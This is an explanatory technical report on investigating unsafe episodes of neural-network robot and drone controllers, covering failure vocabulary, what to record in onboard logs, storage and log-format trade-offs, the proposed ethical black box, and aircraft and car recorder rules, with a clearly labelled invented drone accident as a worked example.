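# Failure forensics for learned robot and drone controllers: recording, classifying and replaying unsafe episodes

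## What failure forensics is and why learned controllers need their own

Failure forensics is the investigation of unsafe episodes. An episode is one bounded stretch of a machine's operation, such as a flight, a drive or an attempt at a task. It is unsafe if it caused harm, broke a stated safety limit or came close to doing either. An unsafe episode without damage or injury is called a near miss. This report covers robots, drones and self-driving cars that are run by a learned controller, which is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into commands. Engineers also call this network a policy.

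An investigator wants to know what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) borrows these questions from industries such as aviation and healthcare, where investigations aim to learn and a separate process deals with blame. The paper opens with a fictional case in which an elderly woman collapses at home and her care robot wanders around aimlessly instead of calling for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) gives the example of a recreational drone that cuts a power line and kills someone, with no recorder on board to help investigators explain the accident. Such concerns led to proposals for an "ethical black box", a robot counterpart to the flight recorder.

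Most failure forensics is routine. Winfield and colleagues point out that airlines and hospitals each carry out hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year, many of them into near misses. Robot engineers have reason to do the same, because things go wrong fast and a person supervising a live robot has little attention to spare. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this as a reason to log everything and study it afterwards.

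Failure forensics overlaps with testing and monitoring, but it starts from one episode that has already happened, under conditions nobody chose, and traces it back to its cause. Testing before deployment estimates how often a controller will fail under conditions that engineers chose in advance. Monitoring watches a run in progress and raises an alarm. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, similarly distinguishes monitoring, which determines whether a run is going wrong, from diagnosis, which determines which failure it is and what caused it.

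A system can be good at detecting failures in time without being good at explaining them, and vice versa. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that also writes a short explanation of each failure it catches. In one attempt, its alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. On one of the robot networks in the study, the failure type it named matched the simulator's for only 33% of the failures it detected.

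### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, the controller computes a command, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) organize their survey of the field around this loop because a robot's actions change both the world and what the robot observes next.

The feedback loop between a controller's commands and its sensor inputs makes failures hard to investigate. If a drone drifts half a metre to the left, its camera images change, so its controller issues different commands, which change its path again. By the time the drone collides with something, almost every recorded value looks abnormal, mostly because of something that happened earlier. The largest deviation in the log is therefore a poor guide to the cause.

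### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or suspected cause of an error.

A robot arm moves cups from a table to a shelf. One evening a technician remounts its camera two centimetres to the left and forgets to recalibrate. The fault is the stored camera position, which is now wrong. It stays dormant overnight because the arm is idle. It becomes active in the morning, when the arm looks for a cup and the software computes a cup position that is two centimetres off. This wrong position is the error. The failure occurs when the gripper arrives beside the cup and knocks it off the table. The symptom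 is what a bystander sees, the cup on the floor. Many errors never do any harm, and with a wider gripper this one might not have either.

The labels depend on where one draws the boundary. The wrong position is a failure of the vision software, but an external fault for the gripper's controller. Avižienis and colleagues describe chains in which one component's failure is the next component's fault. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, applies this idea to AI, arguing that a wrong prediction matters if it changed a plan, the plan changed a command, and the command caused physical harm. An investigator who has found a wrong prediction still has to establish those other links.

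A root cause is a correctable factor without which the failure would not have happened. The uncalibrated camera is one, and so is the lack of a start-up check that would have caught it. Gravity was also necessary for the cup to break, but it isn't a root cause because nobody can correct it. An episode can have several root causes, though some researchers prefer to count only one. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) takes the first error from which the robot never recovered and classifies it by the smallest change that would have prevented it. This keeps the statistics simple, but it seems too narrow for prevention because it would leave out the missing start-up check.

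The visible symptom of a failure rarely identifies its cause. Gao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, which could happen because the position estimate was stale, the grasp did not suit the object, or the movement came too late. All three look alike on video. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that its failure categories mark where a failure becomes observable, possibly several steps of the task after the decision that caused it.

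### What changes when a network computes the commands

A programmer who writes a controller by hand might include the rule "if the nearest obstacle is closer than 3 metres, brake". If the drone does not brake, an investigator can look up the measured distance, read the rule, and perhaps find that somebody typed 0.3 instead of 3. However, Avižienis and colleagues note that most of the faults left in large programs are "elusive", because they become active only under rare combinations of conditions. Even then, an investigator can read the rules the programmer wrote.

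A neural network has no such line. It consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the network's outputs resemble the desired ones. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) studied a vision-language-action model (VLA) with about 3.35 billion weights. A VLA is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the simulated robot usually picked up the cube, lifted it a few centimetres and let go well short of the bowl, though no source file contains an instruction to let go.

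Abbas and Seraj found the cause by experiment. They took 21 recorded decisions to release the cube too early, held the images, the robot's state and the random numbers fixed, and changed only the wording of the instruction. When they called the cube something else, the network still released it early in all 21 cases. When they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube, it did so in only one to three. They conclude that the network had attached "in the bowl" to the banana alone. This inference from behaviour is well supported, because the same weights succeeded in 22 of 32 simulated episodes with the clearer wording, against 3 of 32 with the original. The case also shows an advantage of learned controllers over human pilots, which is that investigators can return a controller to the exact moment of a failure repeatedly and vary one phrase.

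The cause may also lie in training data collected months before the episode. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several kinds of network to move a small robot arm by imitating recordings of a human operator. With one kind, Diffusion Policy, the arm failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes. The motors were fine, and the network's recorded commands stayed close to the starting position, so the arm was following those commands. The operator's recordings opened with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. After Cowling cut the pause and retrained the network on the same recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 episodes.

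The pause fits the definition of a root cause, but the failure apparently also required a network prone to copying it. Two other kinds of network learned from the same uncut recordings and started in all 610 episodes. Even the combination of the pause and a prone network did not always produce the failure, since two Diffusion Policy models retrained without any trimming started in most of their episodes.

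Randomness also makes failures harder to investigate. Many current controllers generate a command by drawing random numbers ("noise") and refining them step by step into a movement. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) explains that with a common deterministic refining method, the initial noise is the controller's only source of randomness, and shows that different noise sends a robot along different paths through the same obstacles. *MOSS* (2026) similarly reports that in a simple navigation task with four possible routes, the noise behind the first movements was related to the route that followed. Two flights with identical weights and images can therefore end differently, so an investigator learns little from rerunning an episode once and seeing no crash.

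Saving the random numbers helps but may not be enough to reproduce a result. Abbas and Seraj reran unchanged weights from the same simulated starts with the same random seeds (the numbers that initialise a random generator), and about a third of the paired outcomes flipped. On Cowling's physical arm, two tests of the same network differed by an average of 2 successes in 10.

Finally, the weights may change. A company can send new weights to its fleet between missions, but Gao and colleagues note that releasing a new version does not by itself activate it on any robot, so the latest release is weak evidence of what a particular machine was running. Some controllers keep learning while they operate, so the weights an investigator copies after an accident may differ from the ones that produced the unsafe command. A controller with a memory can change its behaviour even while its weights stay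 the same.

Learned controllers still need ordinary software investigation, because ordinary software surrounds the network. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output a desired velocity, which an off-the-shelf commercial drone then follows using its own flight control. A fault in either the network or the flight control can cause the same collision.

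### Commands in batches

Many learned controllers, including most VLAs, output an action chunk, which is a batch of commands for the next few moments. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before switching to a new one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) explains that long chunks make movement consistent but slow the robot's reactions. *πR²* (2026) goes further, saying that in fast tasks a robot in the middle of a chunk cannot respond to what its sensors have just detected.

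Computing a chunk takes time too. At 50 commands per second, one control step lasts 20 milliseconds. Black and colleagues cite a VLA with 7 billion weights that needs at least 321 milliseconds per computation, or about 16 control steps. During the computation, the robot either stands still, as Cowling's arm did, or keeps moving on the old chunk, as in the asynchronous execution that *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) describes.

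To calculate the age of the image behind a command, let Δt be the length of a control step, d the number of steps the computation takes, and s the number of commands the robot executes from each chunk. If the robot keeps moving during the computation, the last command it executes from a chunk is based on an image that is (d + s − 1)Δt old. With d = 5, s = 25 and Δt = 20 milliseconds, that is 580 milliseconds. Cowling's ACT networks, which executed all 100 commands of each chunk at a target rate of 30 per second, moved the arm for more than three seconds based on one observation of the table. An investigator who examines the camera frame from the moment of a bad command may therefore be looking at an image that had no influence on it.

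Failures can also occur when a controller switches from one action chunk to the next. Black and colleagues give the example of an old chunk that passes above an obstacle and a new one that passes below it. Both plans are reasonable, but switching suddenly between them produces a violent jerk that was in neither plan.

### An invented drone accident

In this invented accident, a delivery drone is flying at 12 metres per second down a tree-lined street. Its camera takes 30 images a second, each 640 × 480 pixels. For each image, a neural network computes four command values: the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes, the same outputs as the real drone network in *E2E-Fly* (2026). The network does not output commands in chunks, and a conventional flight controller turns each set of four values into motor speeds. As the drone turns a corner in a gust of wind, a rotor clips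 a branch and the drone falls, hurting nobody.

The drone's speed of 12 metres per second is ambitious, given that *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of 7 metres per second for a real learned controller in a forest. At 12 metres per second, the drone covers 40 centimetres between one image and the next. The last second before the impact contains 30 images and 120 command values.

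Five explanations compete:

| Explanation | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| Wind | The commands were sound, but the gust pushed the drone sideways faster than it could correct. At 2 metres per second, half a second of drift is 1 metre. |
| Late camera frame | The images reached the network late, so the commands suited a place the drone had already left. A delay of 100 milliseconds is three images, or 1.2 metres. |
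| Unfamiliar scene | The training images contained few thin, bare branches, and the network did not steer away from this one. |
| Changed setting | Somebody had altered a value outside the network, such as the camera's exposure or the factor that scales the turning commands. |
| Faulty weights | The drone was running a damaged file, the wrong version, or new weights that avoid obstacles less well than the old ones. |

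The drone might well have cleared the branch in still air, but the gust is not a root cause by the definition above, because nobody can correct the weather. A rule that lets the drone fly this fast and this close to trees in gusty wind could be a root cause.

The explanations can also be true together. Suppose the planned path passes 1.5 metres from the branch. If the drone starts a right-angle turn 1.2 metres late, it ends up 1.2 metres wide of the path and still misses the branch by 30 centimetres. A gust that adds 1 metre of drift would, by itself, leave a gap of 50 centimetres. Both at once carry the drone 2.2 metres off its path and into the tree. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures, when examined later, often prove to stem from several faults present at the same time.

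## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

An investigator can decide among the five explanations for the invented drone accident only if the drone was recording the right data before it fell. Gao and colleagues note of their cup example that telling the possible causes apart requires evidence from each component that might be responsible. Regulations set minimum contents for some recorders but leave most of the choices below to engineers.

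### The layers of the record

Raw sensor data show what information was available to the controller. For the drone, these data are the camera images and motion sensor readings. If glare hides the branch in every image, the investigator can rule out the network as the reason it went undetected.

The timestamps matter as much as the readings. For each accelerometer entry, ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages*, a reference page for an open-source drone autopilot, lists both a general log time and the time the sensor took the sample. Recording both times for each camera image lets an investigator see a delay of 100 milliseconds that would not be visible from the later time alone.

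Software usually crops, shrinks or recolours an image before the network receives it. If an update to this software swapped the red and blue channels, the raw images would still look normal, but the network would receive pictures of blue tree trunks. An investigator therefore needs either the exact input the network received or the raw image and the version of the software that converted it. If the controller works in action chunks, the recorder should also store which image each chunk came from. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle laboratory samples, similarly includes the timing of the evidence and the history available to the controller.

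Investigators need a record of both the command the network proposed and the command the machine executed, because many machines pass the network's output through a safety filter, which is software that limits or replaces commands outside set bounds. Suppose a drone's network proposes turning at 90 degrees per second to avoid a collision, but a filter caps the turn at 45 and the drone crashes. With only the executed command on record, the investigator would see a drone turning too gently and would probably blame the network. The proposal alone would show a sound decision but wouldn't explain the collision. By comparing the two, the investigator can find the cap in minutes.

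Storing both the network's commands and the executed commands also exposes near misses. If the network steers towards a branch and the filter overrides it, the executed commands look fine. With only those on record, the network's weakness would stay hidden until the filter failed to catch a similar error.

*Labference* also separates choice from execution. In its first tests, robots had to move the correct weights onto a scale. A system run by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, whereas some VLAs successfully moved the wrong weight. A log that recorded only "success" or "failure" would not distinguish errors of choice from errors of execution.

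The actuator response shows whether the motors carried out the executed command. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* explains that the autopilot stores both the desired and actual roll, pitch and heading. Its basic motor entries contain only the signal sent to each motor, so a failing motor shows up indirectly, as a difference between the desired and actual angles. Measured motor speeds would reveal the problem sooner.

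The vehicle state covers position, speed and orientation. Software usually estimates these from several sensors, and the estimates can be wrong. *The Mini Wheelbot Dataset* (Hose, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) includes a small balancing robot's own estimates together with measurements from an external motion-capture system. Anyone can check the robot's estimates against those measurements, but a delivery drone on a street has no such reference.

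The record must also show who was in control. ArduPilot logs each change of flight mode with a reason, such as a command from the pilot's transmitter or an automatic failsafe. If a remote operator took over the invented drone 400 milliseconds before the impact, the network was not flying it during the last 12 images. The network's proposals from those images would still be worth recording, because they show what it would have done.

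Finally, the provenance record identifies the software, weights, settings and random seeds. The *ULog File Format*, the log specification for PX4, another open-source autopilot, can store the software and hardware versions, the value of each setting at the start and any later changes. A log can also include the default values, so an investigator can quickly list the settings that differ from them. This covers only the autopilot, so if the network runs on a separate computer, engineers have to record its settings and the camera's exposure themselves.

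A hash identifies the weights more reliably than a file name, which stays the same even if the file is damaged. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents, so changing one weight almost certainly changes the hash.

### What laboratories log

Robot laboratories already log many of these layers, mainly to train and debug their controllers. Hose and colleagues recorded sensor readings, estimated state, target values and commanded torques on board 1,000 times per second. The accelerometers deliver only 200 new readings per second, so the same value in five consecutive rows doesn't mean the sensor has frozen. The researchers also kept the 80 of 383 runs that ended in a crash, because the moments before a crash can be especially informative.

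Their metadata record the individual robot, the floor surface and whether the robot crashed. The listed fields do not identify the network weights, even though many of the experiments ran a neural network. That omission seems reasonable for a dataset about how a robot moves, but it would be a serious gap in an accident record.

None of this explains why an image arrived late, but a record of what the computer was doing can help. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) logged processor use, memory, network activity and the list of running programs alongside the car's own data. If the drone's processor was fully loaded just before the collision, a late image is a more plausible explanation.

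### The storage sum

The invented drone's video takes up far more space than everything else:

| Data | Calculation | Per second | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 640 × 480 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 images | 27.6 MB | 99.5 GB |
| Compressed video | 4 megabits per second ÷ 8 | 0.5 MB | 1.8 GB |
| Vehicle state | 100 values × 4 bytes × 400 readings | 160 KB | 576 MB |
| Network outputs | 4 values × 4 bytes × 30 images | 480 bytes | 1.7 MB |

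A typical drone's memory card can't store raw video fast enough. The fastest card in PX4's *Logging* wrote 2.9 MB per second on average when connected to a flight controller, about a tenth of the rate required. Even with a fast enough card, 32 GB would fill in 19 minutes. With compressed video, the whole record takes about 2.4 GB an hour, so the same 32 GB lasts 13 hours.

Leaving out the network's outputs would save almost no storage, because the proposed and executed commands together take 3.5 MB an hour, the same as an eighth of a second of raw video.

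Compression is harder to judge. It shrinks the drone's video by a factor of 55, partly by discarding fine detail that people are unlikely to notice but a neural network may depend on. For example, if the camera has a 90-degree field of view, and therefore a focal length of 320 pixels, a branch 2 centimetres thick and 6 metres ahead is about one pixel wide (320 × 0.02 / 6). At 12 metres per second, the drone will reach it in half a second.

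The encoder may well blur such a branch into the sky. The network might have commanded a sharp turn on the original image, but too late, and yet not turn when an investigator runs it on the decompressed video. The investigator would then naturally conclude that the network could not recognise the branch.

The recorded outputs can be used to check whether compressed video is an adequate substitute for the original. If the network originally commanded a turn of 60 degrees per second but commands 5 when given the compressed version of the same image, either compression changed the image too much or something else differs, such as the weights. If the two outputs agree closely, compression probably made little difference to that decision.

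Sometimes the network's exact input is small enough to keep. If the drone's software shrank each image to 160 × 120 grey pixels, with one byte per pixel, an uncompressed copy would take 2.1 GB an hour, hardly more than the compressed video. The investigator could then give the network exactly what it received in flight.

Laboratories face the same shortage of storage space. *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025), recorded on a farm robot, stores its images outside the main log in the camera maker's compressed format. An investigator has to match the times in the two files before comparing an image with a command.

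### Ring buffers and triggers

One compromise is to keep compressed video of the whole flight and raw images of only the most recent minute. The recorder holds the raw images in a ring buffer, a fixed amount of storage in which new data overwrite the oldest. A minute of the drone's raw video needs 1.66 GB. When a trigger such as a violent jolt occurs, the recorder saves the buffer's contents and keeps recording for a few more seconds.

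Many robots use ROS, the Robot Operating System, whose programs exchange data as messages. ROS Index's *rosbag snapshot* describes a ROS tool that works like a dash cam, because limited disk space makes constant recording impractical. ROS 2, the successor to ROS, gained a similar snapshot mode in October 2021, which holds recent messages in memory and writes them to disk only on request. The memory buffer is limited by bytes, so adding a second identical camera would roughly halve the time it covers.

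Ordinary computer memory loses its contents when the power fails. If the drone's battery comes loose on impact, the raw images may be lost before the recorder has saved them, because copying 1.66 GB at 400 MB per second takes about four seconds. A ring buffer on a solid-state drive is safer, because most of the data are already in permanent storage.

Choosing the trigger is also difficult. A trigger that detects jolts will catch a collision but not a flight that misses a branch by 10 centimetres. Triggers for filter overrides and operator takeovers would catch some near misses but also cause more false alarms. No trigger can recover events from before the buffer's oldest entry. If somebody changed the camera's exposure before take-off, the last minute of data contains dark images but not the change. The recorder should therefore save settings at the start and small data streams throughout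 the flight.

By default, both autopilots start logging when the operator arms the drone, which enables its motors. Engineers who suspect problems during start-up have to set logging to begin earlier.

The PX4 autopilot also deletes whole flight logs, starting with the oldest, when it needs room for a new one. It can use about 6 GB of an 8 GB card, which holds about 33 hours of logs at the default rate of about 50 KB per second. A drone that flies four hours a day would lose a log after about eight days, so if a resident reported a near miss two weeks later, the log of that flight would be gone.

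Some autopilot boards have no card and only a small memory chip, typically 16 MB, which would fill in about five minutes at the same rate. When the chip is full, ArduPilot overwrites the oldest file. But if the chip contains only the current file, logging stops, so the record of a long flight could end before the crash.

The company must also keep whatever the provenance record refers to. An investigator can't rerun a deleted network from a hash of its weights. A VLA with 3.35 billion weights takes 6.7 GB at two bytes per weight, but one archived copy of each version is enough for the entire fleet.

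### Missing messages

A recorder can lose data while it appears to work normally. According to PX4, most memory cards its developers tested pause several times a minute, for several hundred milliseconds each time. New data wait in a buffer during each pause, and the recorder loses messages if the buffer fills. When logging at 50 KB per second, a recorder needs 25 KB of buffer to cover a 500-millisecond pause. Average speed is a poor guide to whether a card is suitable, because one card averaged 196 KB per second, nearly four times that rate, yet its slowest writes took 500 milliseconds.

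If three consecutive images are missing from the drone's log, the camera may have stalled, which would support the late-frame explanation, or the recorder may have lost images that the network received on time. PX4 helps distinguish these cases by logging a dropout entry that gives the length of the loss in milliseconds, and ArduPilot counts missed entries. A dropout entry covering the same 100 milliseconds would suggest that the recorder lost the images.

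In ROS 2, the recorder receives its own copy of each message, so it can miss an image that reached the neural network or store one that did not. Storing the image's number with each network output shows which images the network used.

Heavy recording can cause data loss. *ros2probe* (2026) describes a ROS 2 monitoring tool in which writing to disk competed with processing incoming data at several hundred megabits per second. The developers moved the writing to a separate thread so both could run at once. The hypothetical drone's raw video alone is 221 megabits per second.

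### Log formats

The common formats differ in how much provenance they include and how well they survive a crash:

| Format | Contents | Provenance | Damage and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 ULog | Autopilot data | Versions, settings and later changes | Readable if cut off; marks the length of dropouts |
| ArduPilot DataFlash | Autopilot data | Software version, board type and initial settings | Counts missed entries |
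| ROS 2 bag | Messages between a robot's programs | Whatever engineers choose to add | Depends on the storage format and settings |
| MCAP | Timestamped messages of any kind | Optional metadata and attached files | Software can recover valid messages from an incomplete file |

A ULog file remains usable when recording stops abruptly, because PX4 requires any program that reads the format to discard an unfinished last message and keep the rest. After a software crash, the autopilot can also append a crash report to a log that ends mid-message.

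ArduPilot's DataFlash logging has an optional replay setting that stores extra sensor data, so that developers can rerun the position and attitude estimation with corrected code. To replay a failed flight this way, the operator must have turned the setting on before the flight.

ROS 2's *Rosbag2* defines a bag as a file of timestamped messages, so a bag can hold camera images and network outputs as well as flight data. The last two rows of the table overlap because ROS 2 has stored bags as MCAP files by default since the Iron release, according to Foxglove, the company behind MCAP.

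MCAP suits large recordings because software can use an index to look up messages by time or topic. An investigator can extract the last ten seconds of commands without reading 100 GB of video. Kaitai Struct's *MCAP* lists separate publication and logging times for each message, along with record types for metadata and attachments, where engineers could store the hash of the controller's weights. According to Lib.rs' *Rust MCAP library*, the library should recover every valid message from an incomplete file.

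These protections depend on the settings. ROS Index describes a "fastwrite" option for robots with little computing power, which omits both the index and the check values that reveal corrupted data. ROS 2 warns that a crash may corrupt a bag recorded in an older database format if the settings are tuned for speed, and it offers a more resilient alternative.

ROS 2's *Recording and playing back data* suggests splitting a recording into several files so that one corrupted file does not ruin the whole recording. This is of limited help in an accident, because the file most at risk is the one still open at impact.

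Compressing data during recording can be risky too. In ground tests for the spacecraft experiment in *Learning in Orbit* (2026), compressing a 5 GB bag to about 4 GB delayed its completion by roughly ten minutes. The team also saw a risk that the database would be left unfinished, making its data hard to recover, so they waited to compress the files until after recording, before sending them to Earth. A crashed drone may not have ten minutes of power left, so saving a fifth of the space this way seems unwise.

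### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an ethical black box as standard equipment. It was still unclear what the box should contain, and *What could possibly go wrong?* (2020) proposed experiments to study what accident investigators would need. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft standard for robots that interact with people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022).

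The draft defines one record about the robot and its manufacturer, one about the amount and dates of the stored data, and many records of the robot's operation, which form a ring buffer. The operating records have fields for the demanded and actual position of each motor, the battery level, touch and motion sensors, sound clips, camera images, and text commands and replies. Another field holds a numbered decision with an optional reason. In one example, a wheeled robot turns left and the stored reason is "obstacle detected".

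Data must flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with one of their proposed uses, in which a robot reads data from its recorder to answer a user's question about why it did something.

According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the project built and tested recorders for real robots, including MIRO and the e-puck. The e-puck is a small robot with two driven wheels. Winfield's first data structure for it, described in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), covered the two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery and a decision code, but not yet the camera or accelerometer.

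Winfield and colleagues propose recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and saving a camera image every 10 seconds by default, which suits slow robots. In 10 seconds, the hypothetical drone flies 120 metres and its network processes 300 images. There would be a one-in-ten chance of having a stored image from the last second before the impact. Engineers can choose shorter intervals, but that would not solve the other problems.

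The drone's network doesn't output a reason, such as "obstacle detected", to put in the decision field. Engineers could add a program that writes one, but it would be a guess about why the network acted. Rerunning the network from the stored data would be unreliable because the draft stores gyroscope readings as whole numbers, motor values to two decimal places and images as lossy JPEGs. The checksum guards against accidental corruption but not deliberate tampering.

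Every field in an operating record is optional except dates, times, record sizes and checksums, so a robot could comply without storing a single image or command. The draft, which is presented as an incomplete first version, also has no dedicated field for network weights. Manufacturers could put a hash of the weights in a field that the draft lets them define for themselves. But unless they agree on how to use that field, an investigator would have to learn each company's private system, which a common standard is supposed to make unnecessary.

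## What recorder rules require of aircraft, cars and robots

The ethical black box is only a proposal, but the law already requires recorders on airliners and some cars. Road regulators have borrowed ideas from other kinds of transport. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification*, a British report on low-speed automated vehicles, reviews recording rules for aircraft, trains and ships for practices worth copying. Most of the older rules assume a human operator, so they cover pedals and control columns in detail but not neural networks.

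### Aircraft

An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements of the flight, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech, radio calls and other cockpit sounds.

For airliners built after August 2002, US rules require the flight data recorder to record at least 88 parameters and keep the last 25 hours of operation. The parameters include altitude, airspeed, accelerations, engine thrust and whether the autopilot was engaged. The recorder also stores the positions of the pilot's controls separately from those of the control surfaces, such as the rudder. An investigator can therefore tell whether the pilot failed to press the rudder pedal or the rudder failed to respond. For a drone, the equivalent would be storing the network's proposed command separately from the executed command and the motors' response.

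Cockpit voice recorders that keep only two hours of audio have often recorded over the relevant conversation because they kept running after an emergency. This happened in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 and nobody stopped the recorder in time after landing. European rules now require 25 hours on newly built large airliners, and the US Congress ordered the same change in 2024.

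Investigators can often learn from the voice recorder what the pilots had noticed and intended to do. A neural network leaves no such record, so the nearest substitute is a copy of its inputs and outputs, which investigators can use to rerun it.

Crash protection is the part of aviation practice least copied in cars and robots. The industry standard, ED-112A, requires an aircraft recorder's memory to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. Many airlines also fit a quick access recorder, which lacks this protection but makes data easy to copy for routine analysis.

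Small drones are largely exempt from recorder rules. Part 107, the US rule for commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), requires no flight recorder, although companies that fly beyond the pilot's sight need further permission, which may come with conditions. Most US drones must broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed once a second, but they don't have to store the broadcasts.

The broadcasts would be of little use in the invented drone accident, even if somebody on the ground had saved them. The drone flies 12 metres between broadcasts, and the rule allows position errors of up to 100 feet (30 metres), but a delay of three images would put the drone only 1.2 metres off its path. The investigator would therefore have to rely on whatever the company had chosen to log.

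### The car's event data recorder

A car's event data recorder (EDR) is typically part of the computer that controls the airbags. Part 563 of the US vehicle safety regulations sets the minimum data these recorders must store. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, applies it only to cars and light trucks whose manufacturers have fitted an EDR voluntarily, but a safety group estimates that over 99 percent of vehicles have one.

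Part 563 currently requires 5 seconds of pre-crash data, including speed, accelerator position and brake use, at two readings per second. The recorder saves this data when an airbag or another non-reversible restraint deploys, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

These triggers can miss a fatal accident. A car weighing 1,800 kg that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h slows by only 1.6 km/h (40 × 75 / 1,875), a fifth of the threshold, even if it carries the pedestrian along. Unless a restraint deploys, the EDR may save nothing. Draft changes to the corresponding UN Regulation 160 would clarify the triggers for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

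UN Regulation 160 also limits what an EDR may reveal about people. The version published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. It also does not cover audio or video. These exclusions protect privacy, but without the date and time an investigator will find it harder to match the EDR data to logs from the car's other computers.

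### How many seconds are enough?

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) lengthened the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings per second to ten. The regulator had found in its research that 5 seconds often missed the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections and crashes where a car left the road. At 50 km/h, the longer recording covers the last 278 metres before the crash instead of the last 69.

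SAE International, an engineering standards body, recommends only 5 seconds in J3197, its guidance on data loggers for automated driving. Its EDR committee, a carmakers' association and Fiat Chrysler's US company petitioned for the 2024 rule to be reconsidered (NHTSA, 2025).

The industry's main objection to longer recordings concerns backup power. An EDR holds recent data in temporary memory and must copy them to permanent memory after a crash, possibly without power from the car. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) describes the suppliers' argument that a longer recording takes longer to write and may need bigger capacitors. Those could mean new circuit boards, new housings and perhaps new crash tests. The carmakers' association added that NHTSA had probably overestimated the safety benefits, and that the original deadline might have led some manufacturers to disable their EDRs, which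 would apparently have been legal because EDRs are voluntary.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needs little more than new software and a small amount of memory. It's probably right about the memory. The new rule increases the number of readings from 10 to 200. If each reading contained 20 two-byte values, the record would take 8 KB, less than 1 percent of one raw image from the invented drone. Backup power is a more credible obstacle, but it mostly supports giving manufacturers time to redesign their hardware.

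NHTSA did roughly that, keeping the requirement for 20 seconds of data at ten readings per second but delaying the start by a year, to September 2028. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply in the first year, and all of them from September 2031. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million before discounting.

The UN's working group has had a similar argument. In March 2026 it chose ten readings per second over two, despite industry objections about the burden, because regulators wanted better accident reconstructions. But GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft still marked recording rates as disputed in June.

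Longer recordings matter even more for learned controllers, because some of them act on old observations. Cowling's robot arm sometimes moved for more than three seconds on one observation of the table, so a 5-second record of such a machine might contain only one complete decision. Recording more often also helps, but even ten readings per second would miss two-thirds of the commands from the invented drone's network.

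### The recorder for automated driving

A conventional event data recorder may show that a car braked without showing whether a person or a computer applied the brakes. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) shows which one did. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box and says it can also show whether the automated driving system followed the correct procedure when it could no longer drive.

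The first UN rule to require a DSSAD was UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while a person remains ready to take over. The DSSAD must make an entry when any of the following happens:

- the system switches on or off
- the system asks the driver to take over
- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends
- the system starts a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop
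- the car detects a collision, or the EDR is triggered
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure

Each entry includes the date, the time to within one second and, where relevant, the reason, such as whether the driver switched the system off with a button or overrode it by steering. The record must also identify the software version running at the time. If several entries share a timestamp, their order must remain clear.

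Such a log can show who was driving, but little about how the car was driven. Suppose the system asks the driver to take over and the car then hits a barrier, with the two events logged two seconds apart. Each logged time may be off by a second, so the real interval could be anything up to four seconds. The log also doesn't record the car's path or what its sensors detected.

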